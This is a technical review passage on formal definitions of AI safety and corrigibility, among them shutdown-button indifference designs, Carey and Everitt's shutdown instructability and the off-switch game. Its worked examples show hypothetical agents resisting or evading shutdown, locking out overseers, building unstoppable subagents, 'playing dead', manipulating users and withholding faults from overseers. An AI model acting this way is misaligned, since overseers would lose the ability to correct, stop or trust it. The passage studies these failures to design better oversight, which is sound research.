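The theorem also doesn't show how large the gap is, or whether the errors forbid harmless acts or allow harmful ones. Young proposes the ratio I(O;I)/H(O) as a measure of alignment. Suppose 50 of 100 equally likely acts are harmful. A cautious specification forbids all 50 and also 10 harmless acts. A lax one forbids 48 harmful acts and allows everything else. The cautious one scores 0.61 and the lax one 0.88, although only the lax one permits harm. A safety proof needs a specification that forbids the harmful acts, even if it also forbids many harmless ones.

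Young instead proposes physical limits on what a system can do, using hardware that caps a robot's speed, force or reach whatever its software does. Engineers can state such limits exactly without defining harm, but the limits do little to constrain a system that acts through text.

### Fixing a harmful event instead

Another way to avoid a general definition is to name particular outcomes to prevent. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) do this for a design called Scientist AI in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Its core is a predictor, a model trained to estimate the probability that a statement is true given its data, and never rewarded for the effects of its answers. The designers describe a harmful event H in ordinary language. Before the system releases an answer, a guardrail uses the predictor to compare the odds of H with and without the release. The system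 withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the logarithm of the odds by at least a set threshold.

The designers need not settle exactly what H means, because the predictor can spread its probability over several readings. Suppose H is "a user suffers serious psychological harm", and the predictor gives 70% to a reading that requires a diagnosed illness and 30% to one that includes lasting distress. Under either reading, the risk is 0.1% if the system withholds its answer. Releasing the answer raises the risk to 2% under the second reading and leaves it unchanged under the first. The overall risk rises to 0.67%, which makes the odds nearly seven times as high. A guardrail that lets the odds at most double would block the answer, even though releasing it adds no risk under the more probable reading.

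This comparison uses the probabilities of outcomes under two actions, so it needs no untestable counterfactuals about individuals, but for the same reason it misses what the causal definitions were designed to capture. Treatments 1 and 2 both cut the risk of death from 50% to 20%, so if H is "the patient dies", the guardrail allows both. If the rebels are certain to attack, bombing the refugees does not raise the probability that they will die. A designer could write H as "the system kills someone", but the predictor would then have to interpret "kills", which would bring back the problems of preemption and omission.

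Withholding an answer also acts as a default action here. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding is the cautious choice, and say that cases where it carries its own risks need separate analysis. Small increases in the odds of H can also accumulate. If each of 100 answers raised the odds by 5% and the effects multiplied, the odds would end up about 130 times as high, so the design needs a limit on the total increase as well as on the increase from each answer.

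Their main theorem puts an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, one whose answers would raise the odds of H too far even with the guardrail in place. The limit is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones with a similar training loss, multiplied by the largest factor by which training can increase that share. Nobody can compute either number directly, but Bengio and colleagues argue that both should be small when H requires many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot guardrail would have to misjudge 100 turns with each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, only one predictor in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make them all, although the theorem does not assume independence.

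This argument does not cover harm from a single wrong answer, such as a fatal prescription. It also measures danger by the probabilities an ideal reasoner would assign given the training data, so the guardrail would miss a hazard that the data do not reveal, and the theorem would not cover it.

Bengio and colleagues do not claim to know how to choose H. They say that an H able to withstand optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They argue that their H can be imperfect because it affects only the guardrail and the analysis, and training does not reward the predictor for getting around it. An agent built on the predictor could still search for actions that pass the guardrail, and they leave the safety of such agents to future work.

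In one of their example events, the system meaningfully reduces people's ability to inspect, retrain or shut it down, perhaps by copying itself to an outside server or persuading operators to switch off monitoring. This is narrower than harm in general and easier to recognise, but a formal proof would still need a definition of what it means for a system to leave that ability intact.

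## Corrigibility as indifference to being shut down

An AI system cannot pursue a goal after people have switched it off, so almost any goal gives it an incentive to stop them. It only has to understand that shutdown would leave the goal unachieved, and does not need a survival instinct. The incentive remains even if the programmers made a mistake in the goal and want to correct it. A specification of corrigibility has to remove this incentive without making the system useless.

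### From a detonator to a shutdown button

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, describes an AI whose motives nobody fully understands and a person ready to detonate explosives and destroy it at the first sign that it has turned on humanity. A very capable AI would take control of the detonator, or of the person, before misbehaving. Armstrong proposes adjusting the AI's utility function so that it values an explosion as much as no explosion. The AI then gains nothing by interfering with the detonator, and people can still destroy it if it turns on them.

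The designers can adjust the utility function without understanding it. They choose a chance event, such as the result of a quantum measurement, and arrange for it to set off the explosives. For each possible history before the event, they add a constant to the utility of every world where the event happens. The constant makes the average utility of those worlds equal to the average for the worlds where the event doesn't happen. Armstrong proves that the AI's decisions before the event then do not depend on how probable the event is.

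An AI can't influence a quantum measurement, but it may be able to influence a person who decides whether to press a button. Armstrong also warned that an AI able to rewrite itself might undermine the arrangement. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, a paper that Armstrong co-wrote, took up both problems. They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists many forms of correction. At a minimum, it:

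- tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off;
- does not try to manipulate or deceive them;
- tends to repair safety measures if they break, or at least reports the damage;
- preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds other systems.

Soares and colleagues object to getting this behaviour by penalising manipulation, because the agent would then have a reason to search for ways of influencing people that the definition of manipulation misses. They want an agent that has no reason to look for such loopholes.

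They concentrate on the shutdown problem, which concerns an agent that maximises expected utility and has a shutdown button. Its utility function should meet five requirements:

1. After a press, it gives the agent a reason to shut down.
2. It gives the agent no reason to prevent a press.
3. It gives the agent no reason to press the button itself or otherwise cause a press.
4. It gives the agent a reason to build subagents and successors only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
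5. Otherwise, the agent pursues its normal goal.

### The compensating term

In their model, the agent acts once, observes whether someone has pressed the button, and acts again. A normal payoff, U_N, measures success at the task, and a shutdown payoff, U_S, rewards shutting down properly. The model takes U_S as given, but U_S is difficult to write. For example, an agent halfway through constructing a building might endanger people by stopping all its machinery at once.

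Suppose the task is worth 10 and a proper shutdown is worth 0. The programmers will press the button with probability 0.3 unless the agent locks them out of the room, which lowers its utility by 1. Suppose also that the agent receives U_N if the button is not pressed and U_S if it is. Its expected utility is then 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 if it leaves the button alone and 10 − 1 = 9 if it locks the programmers out, so it locks them out.

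A fixed payment for shutting down does not reliably solve this. With a payment of 5, leaving the button alone earns 8.5, so the agent still blocks it. With a payment of 12, leaving the button alone earns 10.6, but the agent can get 12 by pressing it. A payment of 10 makes the agent indifferent, but only until the value of the task changes. If a setback cuts that value to 5, the agent gains by pressing its own button, and if a windfall raises it to 20, by blocking it.

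Soares and colleagues therefore make the payment depend on the agent's first action, a₁. The agent receives U_N if there is no press and U_S + f(a₁) if there is one, where

f(a₁) = E[U_N given no press, after a₁] − E[U_S given a press, after a₁].

The first term compensates the agent for the task it has to abandon, and the second cancels whatever it expects to get from shutting down. In the example, an agent that leaves the button alone has f = 10 − 0 = 10, so it gets 10 whether or not anyone presses it. Blocking the button still gives it 9, so the agent leaves the button alone.

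They prove three results about this design. After the button is pressed, the agent does exactly what an agent with only the shutdown payoff would do, because f does not depend on the second action. Before a press, it acts like an agent that pursues U_N and believes that nobody will press the button. It also will not give up any expected U_N to make a press more or less likely.

### How the compensated agent fails

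Suppose the button is broken, so the agent never learns when it is pressed, and repairing it would lower the agent's payoff from 10 to 9. The agent then leaves the button broken, which violates the informal criterion about repairing safety measures. The five formal requirements don't include repair, so proving that an agent meets all five would not rule this out.

Suppose the agent needs machines to help with the task, and machines that stop on command cost 1 more than machines that don't. Let U_S be −100 if anything keeps running after a press. With unstoppable machines, f is 10 − (−100) = 110, so after a press the agent gets −100 + 110 = 10. With stoppable machines it gets 9. It therefore builds the unstoppable ones. Soares and colleagues prove that it would do so however large the penalty and however small the saving. This violates requirement 4, which covers subagents and successors.

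An indifferent agent that rewrites its own code has no reason to preserve its shutdown behaviour. Arbital's article *Utility indifference* traces the problem to the minus sign in the compensation term, which compensates the agent for any damage it does to the shutdown outcome. The article advises "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function".

The agent can also gain by causing a press. Suppose the task succeeds only half the time, and the agent builds a device that presses the button whenever the task fails. No press now means the task succeeded, so the expected U_N given no press is 10. The compensation gives the agent an average of 10 after a press too, so building the device is worth 10, compared with 5 for leaving the button alone.

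This breaks requirement 3, which forbids the agent from causing the button to be pressed. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent that could not reach its button might commit to doing damage after every disappointment, so that people would press it.

The agent can also have an incentive to prevent a press. If the programmers would press the button whenever the task succeeded, no press would mean the task had failed, and the agent would expect a utility of 0. It would give up as much as 5 in utility to change the programmers' plans, which breaks requirement 2, the ban on preventing a press.

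*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) helps explain this behaviour. It shows that an agent that considers an event impossible acts exactly like one that gets the same fixed reward whenever the event happens. For example, someone who is sure that a coin can't land heads will bet on tails at any odds, and so will someone whose payoff is fixed if it lands heads. This equivalence holds for events that the agent can't influence. The compensated agent can influence whether the button is pressed, but it still acts as though nobody will press it. If every failure leads to a press, the agent therefore acts as though failure were impossible.

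This is consistent with the theorem that the agent won't give up any expected U_N to change the probability of a press, because building the device raises the expected U_N given no press from 5 to 10. The theorem therefore does not rule out the agent trying to cause a press.

### Setting the button by intervention

Causal indifference, which grew out of work by Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor, replaces the condition "given no press" with an intervention. The agent evaluates each action once with the press set to happen and once with it set not to happen, regardless of what would have caused the press. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes this as a kind of path-specific objective, the method that removed the signaller's incentive to deceive in the war game.

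Suppose the agent gives a weight of 0.3 to the case with a press and 0.7 to the case without one. With unstoppable machines it expects 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 100 = −23, and with stoppable ones 0.7 × 9 = 6.3, so it pays for the stoppable ones. The device that presses the button after a failure is now useless, because the task still fails half the time when the agent sets the button to "not pressed". The two designs compare as follows:

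| Choice | 2015 compensation | Causal indifference |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone, or pay 1 to lock people out | 10 or 9 | 7 or 6.3 |
| Pay 1 to repair a broken button, or leave it broken | 9 or 10 | 6.3 or −23 |
| Pay 1 for stoppable machines, or build unstoppable ones | 9 or 10 | 6.3 or −23 |
| With a task that fails half the time, leave the button alone, or arrange a press after each failure | 5 or 10 | 3.5 or 3.5 |

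The weight on a press is another outside input. If that weight is below about 1%, the agent would build the unstoppable machines again, despite the penalty of 100.

Carey and Everitt's main criticism is that causal indifference gives the agent no reason to inform people properly. Suppose the programmers have not noticed a fault in the agent, and telling them carries a penalty of 1. The agent values telling them at 6.3 and staying silent at 7, so it stays silent, and they may not press the shutdown button when they should. Carey and Everitt's own definition of a controllable agent therefore takes the overseer's judgement into account.

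Arbital raises a different doubt, that the agent may misbehave because it ignores how a button press is connected to other events. For example, if people would press the button mainly during a fire, the agent would still plan for a press on an ordinary day, and might not prepare to shut down safely in a fire.

Armstrong and O'Rourke achieve something similar with real chance events. In their example, a robot at a concert gives wristbands to adults and later sells drinks. It loses a point when a human checks a guest's identity card and finds that the robot got the wristband wrong, which can happen to only one guest in a hundred. If the robot also earns a point for each drink it sells to someone with a wristband, it does best by giving wristbands to everyone, which earns 0.99 points per guest on average, compared with about 0.50 for giving them only to guests who look old enough.

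The proposed solution makes the reward for drinks depend only on guests whom a human has checked. The robot gains a point for serving a checked adult and loses a point for serving a checked minor. It cannot influence who is checked and usually cannot tell who has been, so it does best by giving wristbands and drinks only to guests it believes are adults.

The Alignment Forum post *the best value indifference method so far* applies the idea to a shutdown button. Rare quantum events force or prevent a press, and the agent's payoff depends only on those cases. In these cases chance determines whether the button is pressed, much as a coin toss determines who gets the drug in a randomised trial.

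Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that an agent of this type pursues its shutdown goal once the button is certain to be pressed, and its normal goal once the button is certain not to be pressed. The proof requires that the agent always considers at least one of the two kinds of chance event possible. If it learned that a person had pressed the button and that no chance event had contributed, it would value every outcome equally and have no reason to shut down.

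### Compensation that the agent preserves

Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, keeps the compensation but calculates it from the state of the world when the button is pressed. It equals the value of pursuing the normal goal from then on minus the value of pursuing the shutdown goal. If the task has already failed, the normal goal is worth 0, so the compensation no longer makes up for the failure. Arranging for the button to be pressed after each failure is then worth 5, the same as leaving the button alone.

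The 2015 formula instead goes back to the step before the shutdown button was pressed and estimates what would have followed if it had not been pressed. If the agent was certain that the button would be pressed, the formula is undefined because it conditions on an event of probability zero. Armstrong had warned of a similar division by zero in 2010.

Holtman tested the new formula in a simulated car factory. The agent gets a reward of 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car until people press a button to end petrol production, after which it loses 2 for each petrol car. People will press the button after six steps, but in any step the agent can build nine cars instead of ten and use the remaining capacity to lobby for a delay. Without compensation, the agent lobbied whenever lobbying had any effect, but with Holtman's compensation it did not lobby at any of the levels of influence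 tested.

The agent in this model can also rewrite its own reward function, and Holtman proves that it has a reason to preserve the part that governs its behaviour after a press. The compensation is calculated as if the agent will achieve the best shutdown still possible. In the earlier example, an agent that rewrote itself to ignore the button would get −100 after a press, plus compensation of 10 − 0, for a total of −90. If it kept its shutdown behaviour, it would get 10.

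This does not stop the agent from building unstoppable machines, because they lower the value of even the best available shutdown to −100, and the compensation rises to match. Holtman therefore adds a sixth requirement, that the agent maintain the equipment needed for a minimally successful shutdown. To meet it, the agent receives a large penalty before the button is pressed if the best available shutdown is worth less than a set threshold. In the simulation, the agent then gives up one car to protect its ability to make electric cars, which it needs only after the button is pressed.

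Holtman's main proofs establish that before the shutdown button is pressed, the agent acts exactly like one with only the normal goal and the penalty, and that after the press it acts exactly like one with only the shutdown goal. The proofs assume that the agent always chooses an action that preserves its reward function. Whether it does so depends on its surroundings. In one simulation, an outsider offers the agent extra petrol cars if it deletes the compensation from its reward function. The agent refuses four cars and accepts six. With a penalty of 10,000 for changing the reward function, the offer must reach about 5,000 cars before the agent accepts.

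The proofs also assume that the rest of the world reacts the same way whichever reward function the agent has. Without this assumption, the agent can gain by building a device that would sabotage electric car production if the agent had only the shutdown goal. The device never activates in reality, but it lowers the value that the compensation subtracts. An agent with such a device lobbies for the button to be pressed earlier. Holtman gives a revised formula that does not require this assumption.

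Other parts of the design rest on argument. Holtman relies on physical measures to make tampering with the button take a lot of resources, and expects advanced agents to prefer subagents they can stop, because they may want to give those subagents new tasks. A later paper by Holtman describes an agent that provably meets all six requirements but still does some lobbying for other reasons.

Indifference also makes the agent plan badly, because it invests as though nobody will ever press the button. For example, it will stop production to improve a petrol assembly line that it will never use.

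### Small gains from tampering

These designs remove one reason to tamper with the button, but they don't give the agent a reason to leave it alone. Suppose that locking the programmers out, instead of lowering utility by 1, saves electricity worth 0.1. The compensated agent gets 10.1 if it locks them out and 10 if it doesn't. Under causal indifference, the figures are 7.07 and 7. In Holtman's simulations, the agent prefers to press or disable the button if doing so raises production by 1%.

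*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) found the same brittleness in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). In CIRL, an AI tries to maximise a person's reward without knowing exactly what that reward is, and learns about it from what the person does. The AI normally has a reason to obey a shutdown order, because the order is evidence that continuing would be bad.

Carey supposes a 10% chance that a programming error reverses a sign in the AI's reward function. Half the time, the AI can take an action whose true value is -50 but which the faulty AI values at 54, so the faulty AI takes it whatever people tell it. The error and the action occur together in 5% of cases, which reduces the average result by 2.5. That is more than the 2 that people can gain at best in the other cases.

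Carey then makes the AI shut down on command and compensates it for doing so, but gives it a way around the point at which people can stop it. If this detour slightly lowers the faulty AI's reward, the AI allows people to shut it down, and they can get 0.9 on average. If the detour slightly raises its reward, the AI takes it, and people can't get a positive average result whatever instructions they give. The AI then has a reason to avoid the button, and Carey notes that the detour can also be read as the AI removing the parts of itself that carry out a shutdown. These are failures of requirements 2 and 4.

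Making the AI exactly indifferent to the detour would leave its choice undefined. People could break the ties, but the AI would be indifferent between shutting down and its best alternative whenever it could shut down, so it would defer to people at every such point. This would defeat the purpose of giving it autonomy.

The agent also has no reason to protect the compensation itself. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that an agent would neither gain nor lose by deleting it, and they suggest making the compensation slightly inexact.

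Holtman tried giving the agent 90% of the compensation. In the example with the button, this agent would give up some value to get stoppable machines, which are now worth 8.73 to it, compared with 6.7 for unstoppable ones. But it would also give up as much as 0.3 to prevent a press. Holtman's simulated agent likewise avoided an unstoppable assembly line but did some lobbying. Soares and colleagues thought that a solution might require agents that don't maximise a utility function, and some later designs give an agent more than one utility function.

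### Agents that seek shutdown

Some recent proposals allow an AI to cause its own shutdown. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, suggest giving an AI no final goal except its own shutdown, keeping the shutdown button out of reach, and offering access in return for useful work. If the AI learned to hack its way to the button, it would shut down instead of using the skill against people. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, makes shutdown the primary goal and the task a secondary one, and puts the button just outside a deliberately weak barrier, with a much stronger barrier beyond it. An AI that seeks shutdown has a reason to manipulate or frighten people into shutting it down. Goldstein and Robinson reply that this failure is fairly safe, and that designers can adjust the AI's surroundings until useful work is the easier route to shutdown. They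 concede that the AI may resist attempts to remove its shutdown goal. Conitzer worries that people would respond to each unwanted shutdown by strengthening the inner barrier, until only a dangerous AI could get through it.

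## Corrigibility as a joint property of agent and overseer: shutdown instructability

A shutdown button protects people only if they press it when they should. The indifference designs remove an agent's reason to interfere with the button, but they do not address whether people will use it well. Carey and Everitt define shutdown instructability, a property that depends on both the agent and the overseer, and prove that it protects the overseer from loss on average.

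### A chatbot and its user

Their example is a highly capable chatbot trained to maximise the time a user spends talking to it. It could steer the conversation so that the user never asks to stop, or open a new chat window when the user does ask.

In their model, half of users benefit from talking to the chatbot and half do not. A conversation that continues is worth 1 to a user who benefits and −1 to one who does not, and stopping is worth 0. The chatbot first decides whether to manipulate the user, which reverses the user's request, so that users who would be better off stopping ask to continue, and the others ask to stop. It then decides whether to follow the request or do the opposite. This gives four policies:

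| Policy | Who asks to stop | Whose conversation stops | Average value to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect and obey | Users who do not benefit | Users who do not benefit | 0.5 |
| Manipulate and obey | Users who benefit | Users who benefit | −0.5 |
| Respect and invert | Users who do not benefit | Users who benefit | −0.5 |
| Manipulate and invert | Users who benefit | Users who do not benefit | 0.5 |

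Respect-and-obey and manipulate-and-invert give every user the same result, but only a user of the respect-and-obey chatbot controls it.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Let H = 0 mean that the human asks for shutdown, S = 0 that the system and all its subagents have shut down, and U the human's utility. A policy is shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

- **Obedience:** if we set H to 0 by intervention, then S = 0 with probability 1.
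- **Vigilance:** the human always asks for shutdown if, given what they know, the agent's actual policy has a lower expected U than shutting down.
- **Caution:** the expected U is at least 0 if we set S to 0 by intervention.

Obedience rules out the new chat window. Its definition intervenes on the user's request, so it also covers requests that the user would never make in practice. Without the intervention, a chatbot that talked every user out of asking it to shut down would count as obedient. Carey and Everitt call a policy weakly shutdown instructable if it is cautious, ensures vigilance and never ignores a request that actually occurs.

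An agent that builds machines it cannot stop also fails the obedience condition, as does one that leaves its shutdown button broken.

Vigilance rules out lies and threats that keep people from asking for shutdown when they should. The manipulate-and-obey chatbot fails this condition because users who would be better off stopping do not ask to. Unnecessary requests are allowed, so someone who always asks for shutdown is vigilant no matter how little they know.

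The caution condition rules out agents that make themselves indispensable. Suppose an AI system takes over an electricity network, so that the value to people is −10 if it is shut down and −5 if it continues. A vigilant overseer will not ask for shutdown, and the system would obey if they did, but people are still left with −5. The system is not cautious, because shutting it down has a negative value.

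### Why the conditions guarantee a benefit

Carey and Everitt call a policy beneficial if the human's expected utility is at least 0, which stands for a neutral level of welfare. They prove that every shutdown-instructable policy is beneficial:

1. Consider everything the human might know when deciding whether to ask for shutdown. Suppose that, given some of these possible states of knowledge, the agent's policy is expected to be worse than shutting down.
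2. By vigilance, the human then asks for shutdown, and by obedience the agent shuts down.
3. The policy therefore gives the same result as shutting down in these cases.
4. In every other case, the policy is expected to be at least as good as shutting down.
5. Averaging over all cases, the policy is at least as good as shutting down, which is worth at least 0 by caution.

Step 3 contradicts the supposition in step 1, so these cases never arise under a shutdown-instructable policy. In the chatbot example, a user who does not benefit asks to stop and gets 0, the same as from shutting down, while a user who benefits continues and gets 1.

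The theorem guarantees only that the human does not fall below the neutral level on average. For example, a chatbot that ends every conversation immediately is shutdown instructable but useless. The modeller chooses the neutral level, so it is an outside input, much like the default in definitions of harm.

Vigilance has to hold with probability 1, which no real overseer achieves. But if the human has probability p of failing to ask for shutdown when they should, and continuing is never worse than shutting down by more than B, the proof still shows that the average utility is at least −pB. If p is 1%, this bound is −0.01 when B is 1, as with a bad conversation, but −10 when B is 1,000.

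### Shutdown alignment and non-obstruction

Shutdown instructability requires constant supervision. An agent could work out for itself when to stop, so Carey and Everitt call a policy shutdown-aligned if it always shuts down when the human's information implies that continuing would be worse. Such a policy may ignore the human's request. If it is also cautious, it is beneficial, by nearly the same proof as for shutdown instructability.

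The manipulate-and-invert chatbot is shutdown aligned. It knows that it has reversed the user's request, so it can infer what is good for the user and do it. The user gets the right result but has no control over the chatbot.

This matters if the chatbot is wrong about the user. Suppose users' values change, so that continuing is worth 1 to those who ask to continue and −1 to those who ask to stop. The respect-and-obey chatbot still gives them 0.5 on average. The manipulate-and-invert chatbot stops when they want to continue and continues when they want to stop, for an average of −0.5. (Carey and Everitt give −1 for their version of this case, which is also worse than the 0 from shutting down.)

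They use this idea, which the AI safety researcher Alex Turner proposed informally, to define non-obstruction. A policy is non-obstructive for a set of possible changes in the human's values and behaviour if, after each change, following the policy is at least as good for the human as shutting down.

Carey and Everitt prove that a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive for every change that does not undermine the human's vigilance. To show that obedience and vigilance imply non-obstructiveness, they reapply the earlier proof after the change. For the converse, they take a policy that sometimes disobeys, or sometimes leaves the human unaware that shutdown is needed, and construct a utility function with an enormous penalty in exactly those cases.

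Non-obstruction does not require caution. In this example, the AI system that controls the electricity network is non-obstructive because a loss of 5 is better than a loss of 10.

They also argue that an agent unsure of the human's values can be shutdown aligned only by following instructions. By their theorem, a shutdown-aligned policy is weakly shutdown instructable if it is cautious, does not always shut down, and controls shutdown through its own decision. The theorem also requires the agent to give some probability to continuing being worse than shutting down whenever the human might ask for shutdown or fail to be vigilant.

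As printed, this theorem applies to very few cases. A shutdown-aligned policy is never expected to be worse than shutting down, for the reason given in step 3 of the proof. If the uncertainty condition refers to the agent's own policy, as the definitions do, a shutdown-aligned policy can satisfy it only if the human never asks for shutdown. The informal argument remains plausible, but the formal statement does not capture it.

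### When indifference is enough

Carey and Everitt also use their definition to assess utility indifference, which compensates an agent for the task it gives up when it shuts down. They prove that it produces a weakly shutdown-instructable policy, given a large enough penalty for continuing after a request, if:

- every first action that is best for the agent's task, assuming no request for shutdown, leaves the human vigilant;
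- after any such action, the agent is still able to shut down on request;
- whatever the agent does, there is some chance that the human will ask for shutdown and some chance that they will not;
- whatever the agent does, shutting down has an expected value of at least 0 for the human.

The vigilance condition assumes most of what a designer would want to prove. The condition that shutdown be possible fails in the earlier example, where the agent saves money by building unstoppable machines.

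Causal indifference, which evaluates the agent's policy with the shutdown request set by intervention, requires weaker assumptions. Some obedient policy must exist, but the agent's other options may include unstoppable machines. Causal indifference yields the full form of shutdown instructability, but the proof still assumes that the agent's best policy is cautious and keeps the human vigilant.

One example shows how this assumption can fail. An agent gains from manipulating its operator, who as a result sometimes fails to ask for shutdown when it is needed. Both kinds of indifferent agent manipulate the operator, whose average utility is −1/4. Removing the motive to prevent a shutdown request makes no difference, because that is not why the agents manipulate.

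Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns a person's goals while pursuing them, has a different weakness, since the AI may manipulate the person when it expects to correct for the effects. In another example, an operator prefers one of three options, and manipulation distorts the operator's report of which one. The AI manipulates the operator and corrects for the distortion. If its model of the distortion is right, the operator gets slightly more than 2/3 on average. If the model is wrong, the operator gets −2/3. An AI that does not manipulate and follows the report gets 2/3 for the operator either way.

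### Cases the definition allows

Shutdown instructability permits manipulation if the agent offsets it with benefits. In an example from Carey and Everitt, an agent cures cancer and also manipulates people into giving it more computing power. If the cure is worth 10 to them and the manipulation harms them by 3, letting the agent continue is worth 7, so a vigilant human need not ask for shutdown. Most people would not call this agent corrigible, and Soares and colleagues explicitly rule out manipulation in their informal criteria.

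Carey and Everitt say that an agent that is cautious and ensures vigilance cannot avoid shutdown by withholding information. But vigilance depends on what the human knows, so the definition allows some silence. Suppose shutdown is worth 0 and continuing is normally worth 1, but there is a 10% chance that the agent has a fault that makes continuing worth −5. If the agent never reports faults, continuing is worth 0.4 on average, and a human who knows only this need not ask for shutdown. If the agent reported faults, the human would stop it when necessary and get 0.9 on average. The silent agent still meets all three conditions, so the definition only partly solves the problem of agents that have no reason to inform people.

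The definition also does not depend on the agent's intentions. An agent that tries to hide its plans can still be shutdown instructable if the human discovers them and shuts it down. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that corrigibility is partly about what an agent tries to do, but they consider a behavioural definition easier to test. Such a definition needs no access to the agent's internals and does not assume that the agent maximises a utility function.

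The 2015 requirements forbid an agent from causing its shutdown button to be pressed, but an agent that ensures vigilance may have to warn people that they should shut it down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops this ban because encouraging shutdown may be desirable when the agent's actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe.

### The human's part in the guarantee

Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that maximises any reward subject to their three conditions. If some policy meets the conditions, the algorithm finds a shutdown-instructable one. But two of the conditions, vigilance and caution, refer to the human's true utility function. A designer who knew that function could build an agent that maximises it and would have much less need for instructions, since corrigibility was meant to protect people from mistakes in specifying it.

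They suggest approximations instead. AI advisers could debate the merits of a plan, or the agent could learn to explain the consequences of its plans. Penalties for large or irreversible effects could encourage caution. In a later thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, Carey (2024) says that researchers still need a theory of how to assure vigilance, especially of how to give an AI system an incentive to supply the information an overseer needs.

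Obedience does not depend on anyone's values, but it requires a definition of shutdown, which raises the same difficulty as writing the shutdown payoff for utility indifference. Cutting the system's power may also be useless if it has passed its work to other agents.

Some later work handles the three conditions separately. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to modify an agent's goal so that the agent obeys shutdown instructions. Whether the agent also informs the human and shuts down harmlessly still depends on the original goal, which the designers may have got wrong.

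Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, criticises Carey and Everitt's framework for assuming access to an explicit human utility function. Nayebi describes an agent that always waits for the human's decision and sends only truthful messages, and proves that it benefits the human on average. However, the proof uses Carey and Everitt's theorem and assumes vigilance and caution, which are both stated in terms of utility. Nayebi also proves that neither corrigibility nor benefit implies the other.

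The same software can therefore be shutdown instructable with one user but not with another. Suppose a respect-and-obey chatbot talks to a user who never asks to stop and has a 60% chance of being left worse off by the conversation. The user's average utility is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. A proof that the chatbot is shutdown instructable with an attentive user remains valid, but it does not apply to this user.

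### Whether safety carries over to similar environments

Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, study whether a weaker property survives small changes. They treat resistance to shutdown as the central form of power-seeking, because an agent that can't act has no power. Their model is a Markov decision process with safe states, such as having shut down, that the agent can never leave. An agent is safe if it eventually reaches one of these states. The definition doesn't depend on the human's utility function or a model of the human.

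Their first result concerns agents that are nearly optimal for a known reward. Suppose that in one environment every policy within ε of the best possible value reaches a safe state in at most N steps on average. Then in any sufficiently similar environment, every policy within ε/2 of the best value does so in at most N + 1 steps on average. Two environments are similar if each state in one has a counterpart in the other where the same actions bring similar rewards and lead to similar states.

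The theorem also requires that no unsafe state in the new environment closely resembles a safe one. Gunter and colleagues show that the theorem is false without this condition by adding a state that looks almost exactly like shutdown, except that the agent has a small chance of leaving it at each step. If that chance is 0.001, the agent stays there for 1,000 steps on average and then resumes its activity. They call this "playing dead". Even if the change to the environment is arbitrarily small, no nearly optimal policy truly shuts down.

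The second result covers a fixed policy, such as a language model whose parameters no longer change. The model's states include its internal representations of its inputs, and a small change in the environment means slightly different inputs or outcomes. For small enough changes, the probability of eventually shutting down falls by less than the size of the change multiplied by

(number of safe states) × 1/(1 − λ) × (1 + 1/(1 − λ)),

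where λ is higher for agents that take longer to shut down. An agent with a 10% chance of shutting down at each step has a λ of 0.9. With one safe state, the multiplier is 110, so a change of size 0.0001 lowers the probability by at most 1.1 percentage points. If the chance of shutting down is 1% per step, the multiplier is 10,100 and the limit exceeds 100 percentage points, which says nothing. The size of a change also adds up differences across all states, of which a language model has an enormous number.

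Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that the permitted changes may be too small to be useful. They also expect the problem to grow as models become more capable, because a model that can tell testing from deployment will represent the two differently. Developers could at least measure that difference.

Gunter and colleagues' notion of safety is much weaker than shutdown instructability. An agent may ignore requests, mislead its overseers and do damage, as long as it eventually shuts down. Adding a one-in-a-million chance of shutdown to every step makes any agent safe in this sense, since it will then stop within a million steps on average. The definition can include only one of Carey and Everitt's conditions, that shutdown be harmless, if the designers count only harmless shutdowns as safe states. Gunter and colleagues suggest trying to prove a similar stability result for shutdown instructability,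 which would also have to allow for small changes in the human.

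## Corrigibility without a single utility function

Decision theory usually describes an agent as maximising the expected value of one utility function, and the indifference designs adjust that function. Other researchers give up part of this model. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) names three ways to do so in its title. An agent can be unsure which utility function is right. It can have no preference between some options, even when one of them improves slightly. Or it can have non-Archimedean utilities, which here means ranking its values so that no amount of a lower one makes up for losing a higher one.

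### The off-switch game

The off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell introduced in 2017, shows how uncertainty can give a robot a reason to let a person switch it off. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait while the person decides whether to let it act. Its objective is to do what is best for the person, but it doesn't know whether the action would help. Suppose it assigns a 60% probability to the action being worth 10 and a 40% probability to it being worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the person knows the true value and allows the action only when it helps, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the robot waits and doesn't interfere with the switch.

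This result depends on the person's judgement. If the person decides wrongly 40% of the time, waiting is worth only 2, and if they err more often than that, the robot does better to act. *The Veto Variable* (2026) adds that a robot able to get the same information elsewhere may prefer to disable the switch, get the information that way, and then decide. As *Corrigibility Transformation* points out, the robot must also already be trying to maximise the person's utility, and how to build such a robot is an open problem.

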